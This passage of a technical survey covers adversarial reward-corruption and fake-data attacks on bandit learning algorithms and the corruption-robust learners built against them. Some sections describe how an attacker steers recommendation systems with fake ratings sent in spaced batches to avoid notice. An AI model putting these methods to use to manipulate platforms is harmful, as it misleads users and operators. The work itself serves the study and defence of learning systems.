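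The size of the margin matters in practice. Suppose a learner's regret over a million rounds is at most 10,000. With a margin of 1, it plays rivals at most 10,000 times. With the margin of 0.05 in the table, the limit rises to about 190,000 plays. With a margin of 0.01, the limit is a million plays, which is every round, so the bound guarantees nothing. Such an environment still counts as attackable, because T can be larger.

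Wang and colleagues also designed an attack that does not require θ* and estimates only the part it needs.

### A negative margin lets LinUCB resist

Wang and colleagues prove LinUCB's resistance by contradiction. They assume that some attack with total cost C = o(T) makes LinUCB play the target arm in all but o(T) rounds.

Take a late round in which LinUCB plays the target. It always plays the arm with the highest index, so for every other arm a,

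x†·θ̂ + (target's width) ≥ xₐ·θ̂ + (width of a).

The proof then looks at each side:

1. LinUCB has received nearly T rewards from the target. Corruption of C in total shifts the target's estimated reward by at most an amount of order C/T, and the noise adds an error of order √(log T / T). Both go to zero, so the estimate approaches the clean mean.
2. The target's width is also of order √(log T / T), so it goes to zero too.
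3. The width of a is never negative, so dropping it from the right-hand side keeps the inequality true.

Therefore, no rival's estimated reward can exceed the target's clean mean by more than a vanishing amount. Let v be the part of LinUCB's estimate θ̂ that is perpendicular to x†. The parameter θ∥ + v gives the target its clean reward and gives every rival at most slightly more. Using this v in the program would yield a margin arbitrarily close to zero, or better, which contradicts the assumption that ε* is negative.

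In the three-arm example, suppose LinUCB has played the target, (0, 1), in 990,000 of a million rounds, and the attacker has changed the rewards by a total of 10,000. With noise of standard deviation 1, the corruption and noise together can shift the target's estimated reward by at most about 0.05, and the target's confidence width is about 0.01, so its index is below 1.1. The estimated rewards of (1, 2) and (−1, 2) still add up to at least 3.8, so one of them is at least 1.9. LinUCB would play that arm next, and would have switched away from the target long before this point.

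LinUCB is deterministic, so its protection against this strong attacker does not come from choosing arms at random. Even an attack with total corruption T^0.99 fails once T is large enough, whereas BARBAR-RL's guarantee against a strong attacker no longer holds when the corruption reaches order √T. But BARBAR-RL's guarantee limits regret in every environment, while LinUCB resists only attacks aimed at targets that the environment protects.

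If the margin is negative only because of the length limit, the proof also needs θ∥ + v to stay within that limit. Wang and colleagues ensure this by setting LinUCB's penalty λ high enough to keep the algorithm's estimate shorter than 1. If the arms' geometry alone makes the margin negative, as in the example, any ordinary λ works.

The same reasoning applies to an arm that LinUCB plays in only a fixed share of rounds, say 10%, because that is still enough to learn the arm's true reward. So LinUCB plays a target with a negative margin in only o(T) rounds under any attack of cost o(T). If every inferior arm has a negative margin, LinUCB's regret on clean rewards stays sublinear.

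### Ordinary bandits as a special case

In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, each arm has its own coordinate, and the parameter is the list of mean rewards. The target's reward fixes one entry and leaves the rest free. No average of the rivals is a multiple of the target, so without a limit on the parameter's length, the attacker can make the margin arbitrarily large. The same is true of contextual bandits in which each arm has its own parameter vector. This explains why earlier attacks on such learners never encountered a robust environment.

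Wang and colleagues state as a corollary that an ordinary bandit is attackable for every target. In their proof, every rival appears to earn −C, and they choose C large enough to make the margin positive. The margin is then r + C, where r is the target's mean reward. (The published proof has C − r, a slip in the sign.) But they do not check the length limit. With K arms, the squared length of this false parameter is r² + (K − 1)C², and their program allows at most 1. That caps C, and the true margin is

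ε* = r + √((1 − r²) / (K − 1)).

The margin is positive only if r is greater than −1/√K. Suppose two arms have mean rewards of 0.6 and −0.8, and the attacker targets the second. Under the length limit, the first arm can't appear to earn less than −0.6, so the margin is −0.2. With ten arms, the corollary fails for any target whose mean reward is about −0.32 or lower.

Taken literally, the theorem and its corollary disagree about targets with strongly negative rewards, because the answer depends on what the learner knows. UCB1 assumes nothing about the length of a parameter vector, so the attack of Jun and colleagues steers it by making the first arm appear to earn −0.9. A learner that knows the limit on that length can infer from the second arm's −0.8 that the first earns at least −0.6, and it will not settle on the second arm. The corollary is correct without the length limit, and also if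 rewards are never negative, as with clicks.

### When the margin is exactly zero

At ε* = 0, the attacker can make the target tie with its strongest rival but can't put it ahead without touching the target's reward. To show that LinUCB still resists, Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the rivals' widths. If LinUCB plays the rivals only m times in total, the width of any arm that is not parallel to the target is at least of order

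√(log T) · (1/√m − 1/√(T − m)).

Proofs about bandits usually need only upper bounds on these confidence widths, so the lower bound here is unusual. With m = o(T), a rival's width shrinks more slowly than the target's, so LinUCB should favour the rival when their estimated rewards are tied. The proof includes the claim that the rival's width also exceeds the order-C/T error that corruption causes in the target's estimate, but this need not be true.

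In one example, the arms are (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the true parameter is (1, 0). The mean rewards are then 0, 0.8 and −0.8, and the attacker's target is (0, 1). A false parameter that leaves the target's reward at 0 has the form (α, 0), under which the other arms appear to have mean rewards of 0.8α and −0.8α. The attacker can at best create a three-way tie, at α = 0, so ε* = 0.

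The attacker can break the tie by raising the target's reward by a small amount g. Under the false parameter (0, g), the target appears to earn g and each rival 0.6g. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues dismiss this kind of attack because raising the target's reward requires linear cost. That is true for a fixed g, but the attacker can choose a smaller g for a longer run. Let g = T^(−1/4):

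- The attacker adds g to the target's reward in at most T rounds, for a total of at most T^(3/4).
- LinUCB's regret in the false bandit is of order √T, up to logarithms, and each play of a rival costs it 0.4g. It therefore plays rivals at most about √T / g = T^(3/4) times, and each of those alterations is at most about 0.8 + g.

Both totals are o(T), so the attack is small and successful. It works against LinUCB, which was supposed to resist it. If the attacker sets g to √(R(T)/T), it also works against any other learner whose regret is at most some R(T) = o(T) in every environment with permitted parameters. Ma and Zhou's attack on adversarial bandits used the same technique, a change to the target's loss that shrinks over time.

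A vanishing change to the target's reward is enough whenever some permitted parameter makes the target strictly the best arm. The attacker mixes a small share of that parameter into the one that produces the tie, which gives the target a small lead and changes its reward only slightly. Sometimes the attacker has to lower the target's reward. In the two-arm example with a limit of √2, lowering it to just under 1 frees enough of the parameter's length to push the reward of (1, 2) below the target's.

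If no parameter makes the target strictly best, the target's features are a weighted average of other arms' features. This happens in the three-arm example if (−1, 0) replaces (−1, 2), because (0, 1) is then halfway between (1, 2) and (−1, 0). LinUCB's index for an average of arms never exceeds the highest index among those arms, so LinUCB never ranks the target above all of them, whatever rewards it receives. The environment is therefore robust even against an attacker with an unlimited budget.

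Later papers treat the zero case more cautiously. The formal proof by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues covers only negative margins, and their separate argument for zero considers only attacks that leave the target's reward unchanged. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that choose a set of items in each round and see a result for each item. The attacker sets the result of every item outside the target set to zero. The problem is attackable if the gap between the target set and its best rival under this attack is positive, and not if it is negative. The paper excludes gaps of zero because the outcome then depends on how the learner breaks ties.

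Such ties arise easily when sets overlap. Suppose a site can show ads A and B, or A, B and C, and its reward is the total number of clicks. An attacker who wants the site to drop C can hide every click on C, but the two sets then give the same reward.

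## 2022 to 2026: Attackers with less knowledge or less power

The attacker in the proof by Wang and colleagues knows the true parameter θ*, but the attack uses only one fact about θ*, the target's mean reward. An attacker who knows nothing at the start therefore needs to learn only that number. This is hard because the attacker sees the target's reward only when the learner plays the target, and a good learner rarely plays an inferior arm.

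### Attacking a linear bandit without knowing the parameter

Wang and colleagues get around this with an attack in two stages, which first makes the learner play the target and then works out how to keep it there:

1. Before the run, the attacker looks for the parameter θ₀ that would give the target the largest lead over the other arms. If no permitted parameter puts the target ahead, the attacker gives up.
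2. In stage one, which lasts T₁ rounds, the attacker replaces every reward, including the target's, with a reward that θ₀ would produce. The learner soon plays mostly the target, and the attacker records the clean rewards.
3. The attacker averages those clean rewards and uses the result to estimate the attack margin. If the estimate is not positive, the attacker stops.
4. In stage two, the attacker leaves the target's rewards alone and replaces the rivals' rewards, using a false parameter that agrees with the estimate.

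The attacker chose θ₀ without knowing the target's true reward, so the reward θ₀ implies for the target will generally differ from the true one. In stage one, the learner plays the target in nearly every round, and the attacker must change the reward by roughly this difference each time. If the target earns 0.2 and θ₀ implies 0.9, the attacker adds 0.7 in each of those rounds. The total corruption over the stage is of order T₁.

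A short stage one is cheap but leaves a poor estimate. After T₁ rounds, the error in the target's estimated reward is of order 1/√T₁. In stage two, the target's genuine rewards then differ from the false parameter by that amount in every round, which has the same effect on the learner as a small, steady corruption. Against LinUCB, the number of rival plays in stage two is at most of order

√T + √(T₁T) + T/√T₁,

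divided by the attack margin and ignoring logarithms. The middle term comes from the false rewards that the rivals received in stage one, and the last term comes from the error in the estimate. These two terms are equal when T₁ = √T, and the total cost is then of order T^(3/4). For a million rounds and without constants, stage one lasts 1,000 rounds and the attack costs about 32,000. An attacker who knows θ* needs only about √T, or 1,000.

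Robust Phase Elimination, a linear bandit learner designed to tolerate corruption, takes more corruption to steer. Total corruption C adds at most order C² to its regret, so the false rewards in stage one can add order T₁² plays of rival arms. The attacker therefore minimizes total corruption by shortening stage one to T₁ = T^(2/5), which brings the total to order T^(4/5), or about 63,000 in a million rounds. This is consistent with the learner's guarantee, which covers only corruption below order √T when the learner doesn't know C.

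In the attack on LinUCB, the learner's estimate at the start of stage two still contains all the target's false rewards from stage one. Ridge regression uses only the sum of an arm's rewards, so the attacker can correct them all at once by altering a single reward from the target. This alteration is conspicuous because it can be as large as 2T₁. In a million-round run, the learner might receive one reward of about 2,000 when rewards normally lie near or below 1. A system that rejects out-of-range values would block it. The attack on Robust Phase Elimination skips this step because that learner tolerates the old false rewards.

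Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the switch between stages may also reveal the attack, because the rewards follow a different distribution in each stage and a learner with a change detector could notice. They doubt that an attacker who doesn't know θ* could avoid the switch. In the earlier example with (−0.9, 0) as the third arm, only a narrow range of false parameters works, and to avoid the switch an attacker would have to guess one of them before seeing any rewards.

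Whether the environment is attackable at all is often easier to find out. When the limit on the parameter's length plays no role, the sign of the attack margin depends only on the arms' features and on whether the target's mean reward is positive or negative. An attacker who knows that the rewards are clicks could therefore run the test in advance. In general the test needs data and can be wrong. Wang and colleagues tried it on a three-arm environment with a margin of only about 0.005, and it almost never missed the opportunity to attack once stage one lasted more than 50 rounds. (The third arm printed in the paper, (−2, 0), would make the margin negative. The stated margin fits (−1, 0).)

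Wang and colleagues' main simulation used the 30 random arms in ten dimensions described earlier. They averaged ten runs of 10,000 rounds, each in a new attackable environment. The two-stage attack steered both LinUCB and Robust Phase Elimination to the target, but it needed more total corruption than an attacker who knew θ*. The total rose almost linearly during stage one and much more slowly afterwards. Robust Phase Elimination took more corruption to steer than LinUCB and played the target less often. These results agree with the theory, but the simulation did not include robust environments.

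The attacker still has to know which learner is in use, because the best length for stage one depends on it. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a single strategy could steer every no-regret learner in an attackable environment without knowledge of θ*. They also have no lower bound on the total corruption required, so an attacker who doesn't know θ* may be able to succeed with less than T^(3/4).

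### Learners that choose sets of items

In a combinatorial bandit, the learner chooses a set of items and sees a result between 0 and 1 for each item. The number of possible sets can be enormous. For example, a platform that fills ten slots from 100 ads has about 17 trillion sets to choose from.

An attacker could treat each set as one arm of an ordinary bandit. The bound on the attack cost would then grow with the number of sets, which is exponential in the number of items. This attack would still satisfy the definition used so far, because the number of sets stays fixed as T goes to infinity. But until the run reached trillions of rounds, the bound would be larger than T and so would guarantee nothing.

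Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore require an attack to work within a reasonable time. They call an environment polynomially attackable if an attack can succeed against every learner whose regret is at most a polynomial times T^(1−γ) for some γ > 0. A successful attack changes at most T^(1−γ′) item results, for some γ′ > 0, and makes the learner play a target set in all but T^(1−γ′) rounds. It must do so for every T above a polynomial threshold. Both polynomials may depend on the number of items, the size of the sets, and 1/p, where p is the smallest probability with which playing a set reveals one of the items it can reveal. (A user who clicks on the first ad in a list may never look at the second.) The limit on the number of changed results also limits the sum of the absolute changes, which is never larger than that number.

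The test uses the gap mentioned earlier. For a target set S, it is

Δ(S) = (mean reward of S) − (highest mean reward of any other set, if every item outside S always gave 0).

If the attacker accepts any of several target sets, the environment is polynomially attackable when the largest Δ among those sets is positive. If the largest Δ is negative, some learner plays the target sets in at most half of the rounds under any attack of cost T^(1−γ′), once T is above a polynomial threshold.

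As with linear bandits, altering the target's own results by any fixed amount would make the attack too large. For items outside S, the worst result the attacker can report is 0. The learner in the proof is CUCB, which computes an upper confidence bound for each item and plays the set that would be best if those bounds were the true values. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that once CUCB has observed all the items in S often enough, a small attack can no longer shift their estimates much. If Δ(S) is negative, some rival set then looks better than S. If Δ(S) is positive, the attack needed to steer CUCB grows only as a polynomial times log T.

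For example, suppose the test is applied to a navigation service that learns travel times and looks for the fastest route. The attacker reports the maximum time of 1 for every road off the target route. Suppose the target route ends with three roads that take 0.8 each, for a total of 2.4, and a shortcut replaces them with two roads that take 0.3 each. Even at the maximum, the shortcut appears to take only 2, which is 0.4 less than the roads it replaces, so Δ = −0.4 and the attack fails. If the three roads take 0.6 each, their total is 1.8 and Δ is 0.2, provided no other route is faster. The attacker can then add 0.7 to each road of the shortcut whenever the service tries it, and the service soon stops choosing it.

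A rival can win in this way only if it does better with fewer or shared parts. In several other applications, that is impossible:

| Problem | What the attacker does | Can Δ be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | Reports a cost of 1 for every road off the target route | Yes, if a rival route has fewer roads |
| Cheapest network that connects all points | Reports a cost of 1 for every link outside the target network | No, because all such networks without loops have the same number of links |
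| Ranked list, where the user clicks the first attractive item | Hides clicks on items outside the target list | No, if the attacker accepts the target items in any order |
| Choosing k sources to reach the most people | Hides everyone reached by other sources | No, because the other sources appear to reach nobody |

Apart from ties, an attacker can therefore install any target in the last three problems.

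The test also applies to MDPs with finitely many states if the transition probabilities are known. Each state-action pair is an item, and each policy is a set. In 2022 there was no proof that a standard kind of learner resists attack in such MDPs when the test fails, and this result partly fills that gap. After the attack, a rival policy can earn rewards only from pairs that the target policy also reaches, so it can outperform the target only by reaching them more often. Suppose one page gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, and the target policy reaches that page in 10% of episodes while a rival reaches it in 90%. Then Δ = 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The attacker cannot make the page look worthless, because a learner that mostly follows the target keeps collecting genuine rewards there.

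### When the attacker has to find a suitable target

For ordinary and linear bandits, ignorance makes an attack more expensive but does not prevent it. Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed a combinatorial bandit in which it does. Take 20 pairs of items. In each pair, item b earns 0.9 on average. Item a earns 0.8 in 19 of the pairs and 1 in a single special pair. The learner has these options:

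- It can play any one pair and earn the sum of its two items, which is 1.9 for the special pair and 1.7 for the others.
- It can take a safe reward of 1.8, which reveals nothing about any item.
- It can play all 20 b items together and earn their sum plus 0.9, for a total of 18.9.

The attacker wants the learner to play a pair, no matter which one. An attacker who knows the special pair reports 0 for all other items. Playing the b items together then appears to earn only 1.8, the same as the safe option, so the special pair leads by 0.1. No other pair would work for the attacker, because it would earn 1.7, which is less than the safe option's reward, and the attacker can't change that reward.

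An attacker who doesn't know the special pair has to make the learner try one pair after another, since nothing else reveals the a items. To get the learner to play pair 1, the attacker must make the b items of all other pairs appear to have rewards near zero. Otherwise, playing all the b items together would look better. To move on to pair 2, the attacker has to raise the average reward of that pair's b item, which the learner can observe only by playing all the b items together. If the item already has x rewards that average 0.1 or less, raising the average to 0.7 takes at least 2x further rewards, even if each is the maximum of 1. Those plays also add rewards to the record of every other b item, so the total number of such plays at least triples with each new pair. Testing ten pairs takes at least 3⁹ rounds (about 20,000), and testing all 20 takes more than a billion.

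This attacker would still succeed eventually under the old definition, but the new one rules the attack out because the waiting time is exponential in the number of items.

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that attacks on combinatorial bandits are difficult in practice, but their example supports this only weakly. It is artificial, it concerns one learner, and the attack is difficult only because the attacker has to find the one suitable target among many. An attacker with a single fixed target has nothing to learn and just reports 0 for everything else. This works whenever Δ is positive, whether or not the attacker knows that. In ranking, the application closest to an advertising platform, the attack works for almost any target list.

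Their experiments used a network of 1,892 Flickr users for the first, second and fourth problems in the table and 5,000 films from MovieLens for ranking. For coverage, networks and ranking, the number of target plays grew linearly while the attack cost grew more slowly than T. Randomly chosen target routes gave the same result. The researchers also tested 100 target routes that were predicted to resist attack. The learner almost never took them, even though the attack cost grew linearly.

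They had no success with influence maximisation, in which the learner picks a few people to start a message that spreads from friend to friend. Finding the best starting group is computationally hard, so learners use approximations and are not no-regret in the usual sense, which means the theorem doesn't apply. In this experiment, the learner never chose the full target group. That is weak evidence of robustness, because the same was true within 5,000 rounds of the easier coverage problem. However, the share of target members was rising in the coverage problem and showed no upward trend in influence maximisation.

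### Adding fake records

All the online attackers described so far can change a genuine reward before the learner sees it. A restaurant that wants to rise in a recommendation app can't change other people's ratings, but it can post its own from fake accounts. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only add fake records. Each record consists of an arm and a reward within the normal range, and the learner treats it as real.

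This attacker is weaker because it can't erase a good reward or outweigh it with a single reward of −5, but stronger because it can submit a fake record for any arm at any time, without waiting for the learner to play that arm. The attack cost is either the number of fake records or the sum of their distances from the true means, and both must be o(T).

Like the attack on UCB by Jun and colleagues, this one relies on the exploration bonus, which is 3σ√(log t / n) in round t for an arm with n records. If a rival with n records has an average 3σc below the target's, for some c > 0, the learner avoids the rival until about round e^(nc²), which grows exponentially with n. Once n reaches log T / c², the learner will not pull the rival again before the run ends in round T.

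The attacker therefore waits until the learner has played a rival that many times, then adds enough minimum rewards to lower its average. With a million rounds, σ = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the attacker acts after 346 plays of the rival and must bring its average to 0.3 below the target's. If the click rates are 0.8 for the rival and 0.6 for the target, an attacker who knew both would need 577 fake non-clicks to bring the rival's average down to 0.3. With ten million rounds, the attacker would need about 670. In general, the number of fake rewards needed for each rival is of order log T. An attacker who has to estimate the rates must add a safety margin.

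Zeng and colleagues also consider a platform that would notice hundreds of bad ratings arriving at once. The attacker instead sends small batches with pauses between them. Each batch keeps the rival's index below the target's until the next one arrives, and the total number of bad ratings is of the same order as in a single large batch.

The formal theorem assumes that the target's mean reward exceeds the minimum possible reward by three times the confidence radius after a single observation, plus 3σc. With ten arms, σ = 0.5, c = 0.2 and a 5% chance of failure, the required gap is about 5.7, which is impossible for rewards between 0 and 1. Zeng and colleagues point out that it is enough for a cautious estimate of the target's mean to exceed the minimum by some fixed amount when the attacker injects the records. Clicks can meet this condition, but only if the learner has already shown the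 target often enough and the target's click rate isn't close to zero.

The experiment used those settings, with ten MovieLens films and the least popular one as the target. Over a million rounds, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time, whether the attacker sent the fake records all at once or in batches of ten. UCB had played each of the other nine films about 346 times before the attack, which accounts for nearly all the remaining rounds. When the attacker sent the same number of fake records at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time, because a few hundred bad ratings barely change the average of a film that already has tens of thousands of genuine ones.

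Timing also matters for attackers who rewrite rewards. *Delayed Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Olivieri et al., 2024) relates the success of an attack on UCB to the round in which it starts.

The fake-record attack also works on Thompson sampling, ε-greedy and any other learner that rarely plays an arm whose average stays below the best one. However, it relies on the rival arms getting few real ratings because the learner rarely plays them. On a real platform, people also rate restaurants that the app did not recommend. If such ratings arrive at a steady rate, they dilute the fake ones, and the number of fake ratings the attacker needs may grow linearly in T. The model also omits the filters for suspicious accounts that many platforms have.

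### Tampering only before the learner starts

Many systems first learn from a log of past interactions. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) give the attacker access only to that log. The attacker adds fake records with rewards in the normal range before the learner goes live, and all later feedback is genuine. The attack's size is measured by the number of fake records, and its goal is to make UCB choose the target in every round after the learner goes live.

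The attacker can add bad records for the rivals, as earlier attacks mostly did, or good records for the target, as sellers often do. Zeng and colleagues mention Amazon sellers who recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups and refund their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews. A good record for the target helps against all rivals at once, but its effect fades as genuine rewards for the target come in. A bad record helps against only one rival, but its effect lasts because the learner never plays that rival again.

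The hardest target is one whose true mean is at or near the minimum reward. Lowering the rivals is then not enough, since they can't appear worse than the minimum. Suppose the attacker wants the target's average to stay at least ρ above the minimum until the end of the run. With rewards between 0 and 1, the approximate cost is

Tρ + 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ².

The first term is the number of perfect rewards needed to offset T genuine minimum rewards. The second is the number of minimum rewards needed to shrink the bonuses of the K − 1 rivals to ρ. A larger ρ requires more records for the target and fewer for the rivals. The sum is smallest when the first term is twice the second, so two-thirds of the fake records should promote the target. The total is of order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3).

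For ten arms, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, the best ρ is about 0.08. The attacker then needs about 82,000 perfect rewards for the target and 41,000 minimum rewards for the rivals, which together equal about 12% of the run's length. For 100 million rounds, the share falls to about 3%. Such an attack is small by the theory's standard, but a platform would have to overlook more than 100,000 fake records.

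The attacker raises the target's apparent reward by an amount that shrinks as T grows, as in the attack that breaks a tie in a linear bandit.

Zeng and colleagues prove that no attack of this kind can do better. If the target's mean lies Δ above the minimum, making UCB choose it in every round takes at least order

K log T / (the larger of Δ and (K log T / T)^(1/3))²

fake records, with high probability. Near the minimum, their attack matches this bound down to the constant, and any attack with the lowest possible cost must also spend about two-thirds of its records on the target. For a target well above the minimum, K log T records are enough, and nearly all of them go to the rivals.

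However, the attacker must be able to tell which case applies. The theory assumes that the genuine log contains only a few records per arm. With five per arm, as in the experiments, the attacker's cautious estimate of the target's mean is always the minimum. In the example above, the attack then needs more than 100,000 records even if the target's true click rate is 0.5, while an attacker who knew that rate would need only about a thousand. The upper and lower bounds therefore match for bad targets, but they can differ by a factor of 100 for good ones when the attacker has little data.

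Unlike the fake-record attack of 2025, this attack needs no access to the running system and works even on a target at the minimum reward, where lowering the rivals' rewards can at best create a tie. Its analysis also includes a lower bound, which the earlier work lacked. For targets clearly above the minimum, the two attacks have attack costs of the same order if the attacker has enough data to recognise such a target.

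Zeng and colleagues chose a difficult target for their experiments, the film *Glitter*, which only 11 of 669 viewers in the MovieLens data had rated four stars or higher. After the attack, UCB recommended it in every round of every run. They compared this result with that of an attacker who stays active during the run and reports the minimum reward whenever UCB picks another film. Against that attacker, UCB still chose other films almost half the time after a million rounds. *Glitter*'s average reward is then only 0.016 higher than that of each other film, and UCB may need to recommend each of those films more than 100,000 times to detect so small a difference.

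The learner in this model treats every record in its log as genuine. Giving old records less weight, or auditing a sample of them, might weaken the attack, but it would also reduce the benefit of starting with data. A larger genuine log makes the rivals' averages harder to shift, but it also shrinks their exploration bonuses, which helps the attacker. Zeng and colleagues leave open which effect is stronger.

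## 2022 to 2026: The least regret achievable under corruption

Researchers working on defences assume a corruption budget C and look for the learner with the least regret. For ordinary bandits, Tsallis-INF had brought the regret due to weak corruption down to order C. Linear bandits are harder, because a false reward for one arm also distorts the estimates for the others.

### How one false reward affects a regression

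If an attacker changes a reward for arm xᵢ by c, ridge regression changes the estimated reward of every arm x by c · xᵀA⁻¹xᵢ, where A is the matrix that LinUCB builds from its past plays. When each arm has its own coordinate and λ = 1, changing one reward by 1 moves that arm's estimate by 0.1 if the learner has played the arm 9 times, but by only 0.0001 if it has played the arm 9,999 times. The learner is also less certain about a rarely played arm, but the confidence width shrinks only with the inverse square root of the number of plays. Relative to that width, the false reward still moves the estimate about 32 times as far when the arm has been played 9 times.

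The obvious defence is to widen the confidence intervals in proportion to C, as in the learner that Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021) analysed in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. This keeps the learner safe even if all the corruption falls where it has the least data, but makes it explore more in every round. Before the multiplier is applied, LinUCB's confidence widths add up to order √(dT) over T rounds, so raising the multiplier by C adds order C√(dT) to the regret. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of order dC√T if the learner knows C and dC²√T if it does not. Wang and colleagues show that even plain LinUCB, without widening, has sublinear regret as long as C is o(√T), although corruption still adds a term of order C√T.

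Better analysis of the widened learner could not have removed this problem entirely. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an example with a single feature and no noise. In a run of a million rounds, the two arms have features 1 and −1 for the first 100 rounds, and 0.01 and −0.01 after that. The true parameter is 1, so the positive arm is always better. The attacker reverses the sign of every reward in the first 100 rounds, for a total corruption of 200, and then stops.

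The learner now estimates a parameter close to −1. Each later reward has only 0.01² = 0.0001 times the weight of an early one in the regression, so it takes a million uncorrupted rewards to outweigh the hundred false ones. Until then, the learner picks the negative arm and loses 0.02 per round, or about 20,000 over the run. Widening the intervals doesn't help, because the two arms' intervals always have the same width. In general, the regret in this example is of order √(CT), even if the learner knows C.

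### Playing every direction often enough

If the arms stay the same throughout the run, the learner can make sure that it never relies on a handful of rewards. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, used this idea in Robust Phase Elimination, the learner that Wang and colleagues later attacked. It works in epochs:

1. The learner picks on the order of d arms, and a share of plays for each, so that after about m plays the noise error in every remaining arm's estimate is at most of order √(d/m).
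2. It plays the chosen arms in these proportions, but gives each of them at least order m/d plays.
3. It averages each arm's rewards and fits a regression to this epoch's averages alone.
4. It drops every arm that trails the leader by more than an allowance for noise plus an allowance of order d^(3/2)·C/m for corruption.
5. It doubles m and starts again.

Because of the minimum in step 2, total corruption of C can't shift any estimate by more than the allowance in step 4. The arms that survive may be worse than the best arm by about that much, and the learner may play them throughout the next epoch, which is about twice as long. Each epoch therefore adds order d^(3/2)·C to the regret, and there are at most log₂ T epochs. With K arms, the total is of order

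√(dT log K) + d^(3/2)·C·log T,

even though the attacker sees each action before altering its reward.

The constants in the proof are so large that, with five features and a million rounds, a total corruption of 1 adds about 1.5 million to the bound. Bogunovic and colleagues made some practical changes to the algorithm for their experiments, which had 50 arms, five features, 40,000 rounds and a corruption budget of 150. On average, the robust learner did no better than LinUCB or Thompson sampling. But in the two worst of ten runs, the regret of LinUCB and Thompson sampling kept growing linearly, while the robust learner's levelled off.

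### Giving less weight to rewards from unfamiliar directions

Robust Phase Elimination needs to play the same arm many times. A news site whose stories and readers change all the time cannot do that. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, therefore changed the regression rather than the choice of arms. Their learner, CW-OFUL, works like LinUCB but gives each reward a weight

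w = min{1, τ/u}, with u = √(xᵀA⁻¹x).

Here x is the feature vector of the arm the learner played, u is the arm's width before the multiplier, and τ is a threshold. The weights enter both parts of the estimate:

A = λI + w₁x₁x₁ᵀ + w₂x₂x₂ᵀ + … and θ̂ = A⁻¹(w₁r₁x₁ + w₂r₂x₂ + …).

A reward from a familiar direction keeps its full weight, while one from a direction with u = 10τ gets a tenth of it. The effect on regret follows in three steps:

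1. Measured in widths, a change of c to a reward shifts the estimates by at most w·u·|c|. The weight keeps w·u at or below τ, so all the corruption together shifts them by at most τC. He and colleagues set τ to about √d/C, which makes this shift of order √d. The confidence intervals already allow that much for noise, so the multiplier stays of order √d.
2. In rounds with full weight, the widths add up to at most order √(dT). Multiplying by √d gives a regret of order d√T.
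3. In rounds with reduced weight, w = τ/u, so u = wu²/τ. However long the run, the terms wu² add up to only about d, ignoring logarithms, because every play makes its direction more familiar. The widths in these rounds therefore add up to d/τ = C√d, and multiplying by √d gives dC.

The total regret is of order d√T + dC. With d = 5 features, T = 1,000,000 rounds and C = 1,000, the new corruption term dC is 5,000, while the old term C√(dT) is about 2.2 million, which exceeds the largest possible regret.

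In Wei and colleagues' example, τ is 1/200, so the hundred false rewards have a combined weight of about 0.56. The learner needs about 8,300 honest rewards to outweigh them, and its total regret is about 370 instead of about 20,000.

CW-OFUL takes no more computation per round than LinUCB, but its guarantee assumes noise that rarely takes extreme values. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, extended the approach to noise that can have infinite variance. They replaced the squared error with a Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, and updated the estimate with a fixed amount of computation per round. If only the noise's moments up to order 1.5 are finite, the regret bound becomes d·T^(2/3) + d·T^(1/6)·C. Over a million rounds, each unit of corruption then adds ten times as much to the bound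 as it does when the variance is finite.

### The regret that no learner can avoid

Even without an attacker, every learner has regret of order d√T in some linear bandit. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that regret of order dC is also unavoidable under strong corruption, even if the learner knows C.

An example with 20 arms, each with its own coordinate, shows why. One arm earns 1 and the rest earn 0. An attacker with a budget of 1,000 reports a reward of 0 the first 1,000 times the learner plays the good arm, so the learner sees only zeros until it has played that arm more than 1,000 times. It cannot tell which arm to play that often, so on average it plays about half the arms 1,000 times each before it finds the good one, and loses about 10,000 in reward, or dC/2.

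CW-OFUL's regret is therefore as low as possible, up to logarithms, for a learner that knows C and faces a strong attacker.

### When the learner does not know the budget

CW-OFUL needs the corruption level C to set its threshold, but a real platform would not know how much corruption to expect. He et al. let the learner use a guess C̄ instead. The regret is of order d√T + dC̄ if C is at most C̄, but there is no guarantee if C is larger. With C̄ = √T, the regret without corruption stays at order d√T.

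A learner can raise this limit only by accepting higher clean regret. He et al. prove that if a learner's clean regret is at most R(T) in every environment, then in some environment corruption of order R(T)/d makes its regret linear in T. A learner with near-optimal clean regret, of order d√T, can therefore suffer linear regret once C exceeds about √T.

This happens for the same reason that attacks need little corruption, which is that a learner with low regret rarely plays arms that look inferior. Suppose a learner has a clean regret of at most 10,000 over a million rounds. If arm 1 earns 0.4 and arm 2 earns 0, the learner plays arm 2 at most 25,000 times. Now suppose arm 2 earns 0.8 instead, but an attacker subtracts 0.8 whenever the learner plays it. The two environments look the same to the learner, so it again plays arm 2 at most 25,000 times. The total corruption is at most 20,000,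 and the learner loses at least 390,000. Bogunovic and colleagues had proved this result for two arms, with a corruption of twice the clean regret. The extra factor of 1/d arises because a learner with d arms has to divide its exploration among them. At least one inferior arm gets only about R(T)/d plays, and the attacker needs to hide only that arm's true reward.

He et al. note that the corruption limit is higher for learners with worse clean regret. A learner whose clean regret is of order T^0.75 may tolerate corruption well above √T. If CW-OFUL sets its guess C̄ to R(T)/d, its clean regret is of order R(T) and it tolerates corruption up to order R(T)/d. This is the same order at which the theorem shows that every learner with such clean regret can fail.

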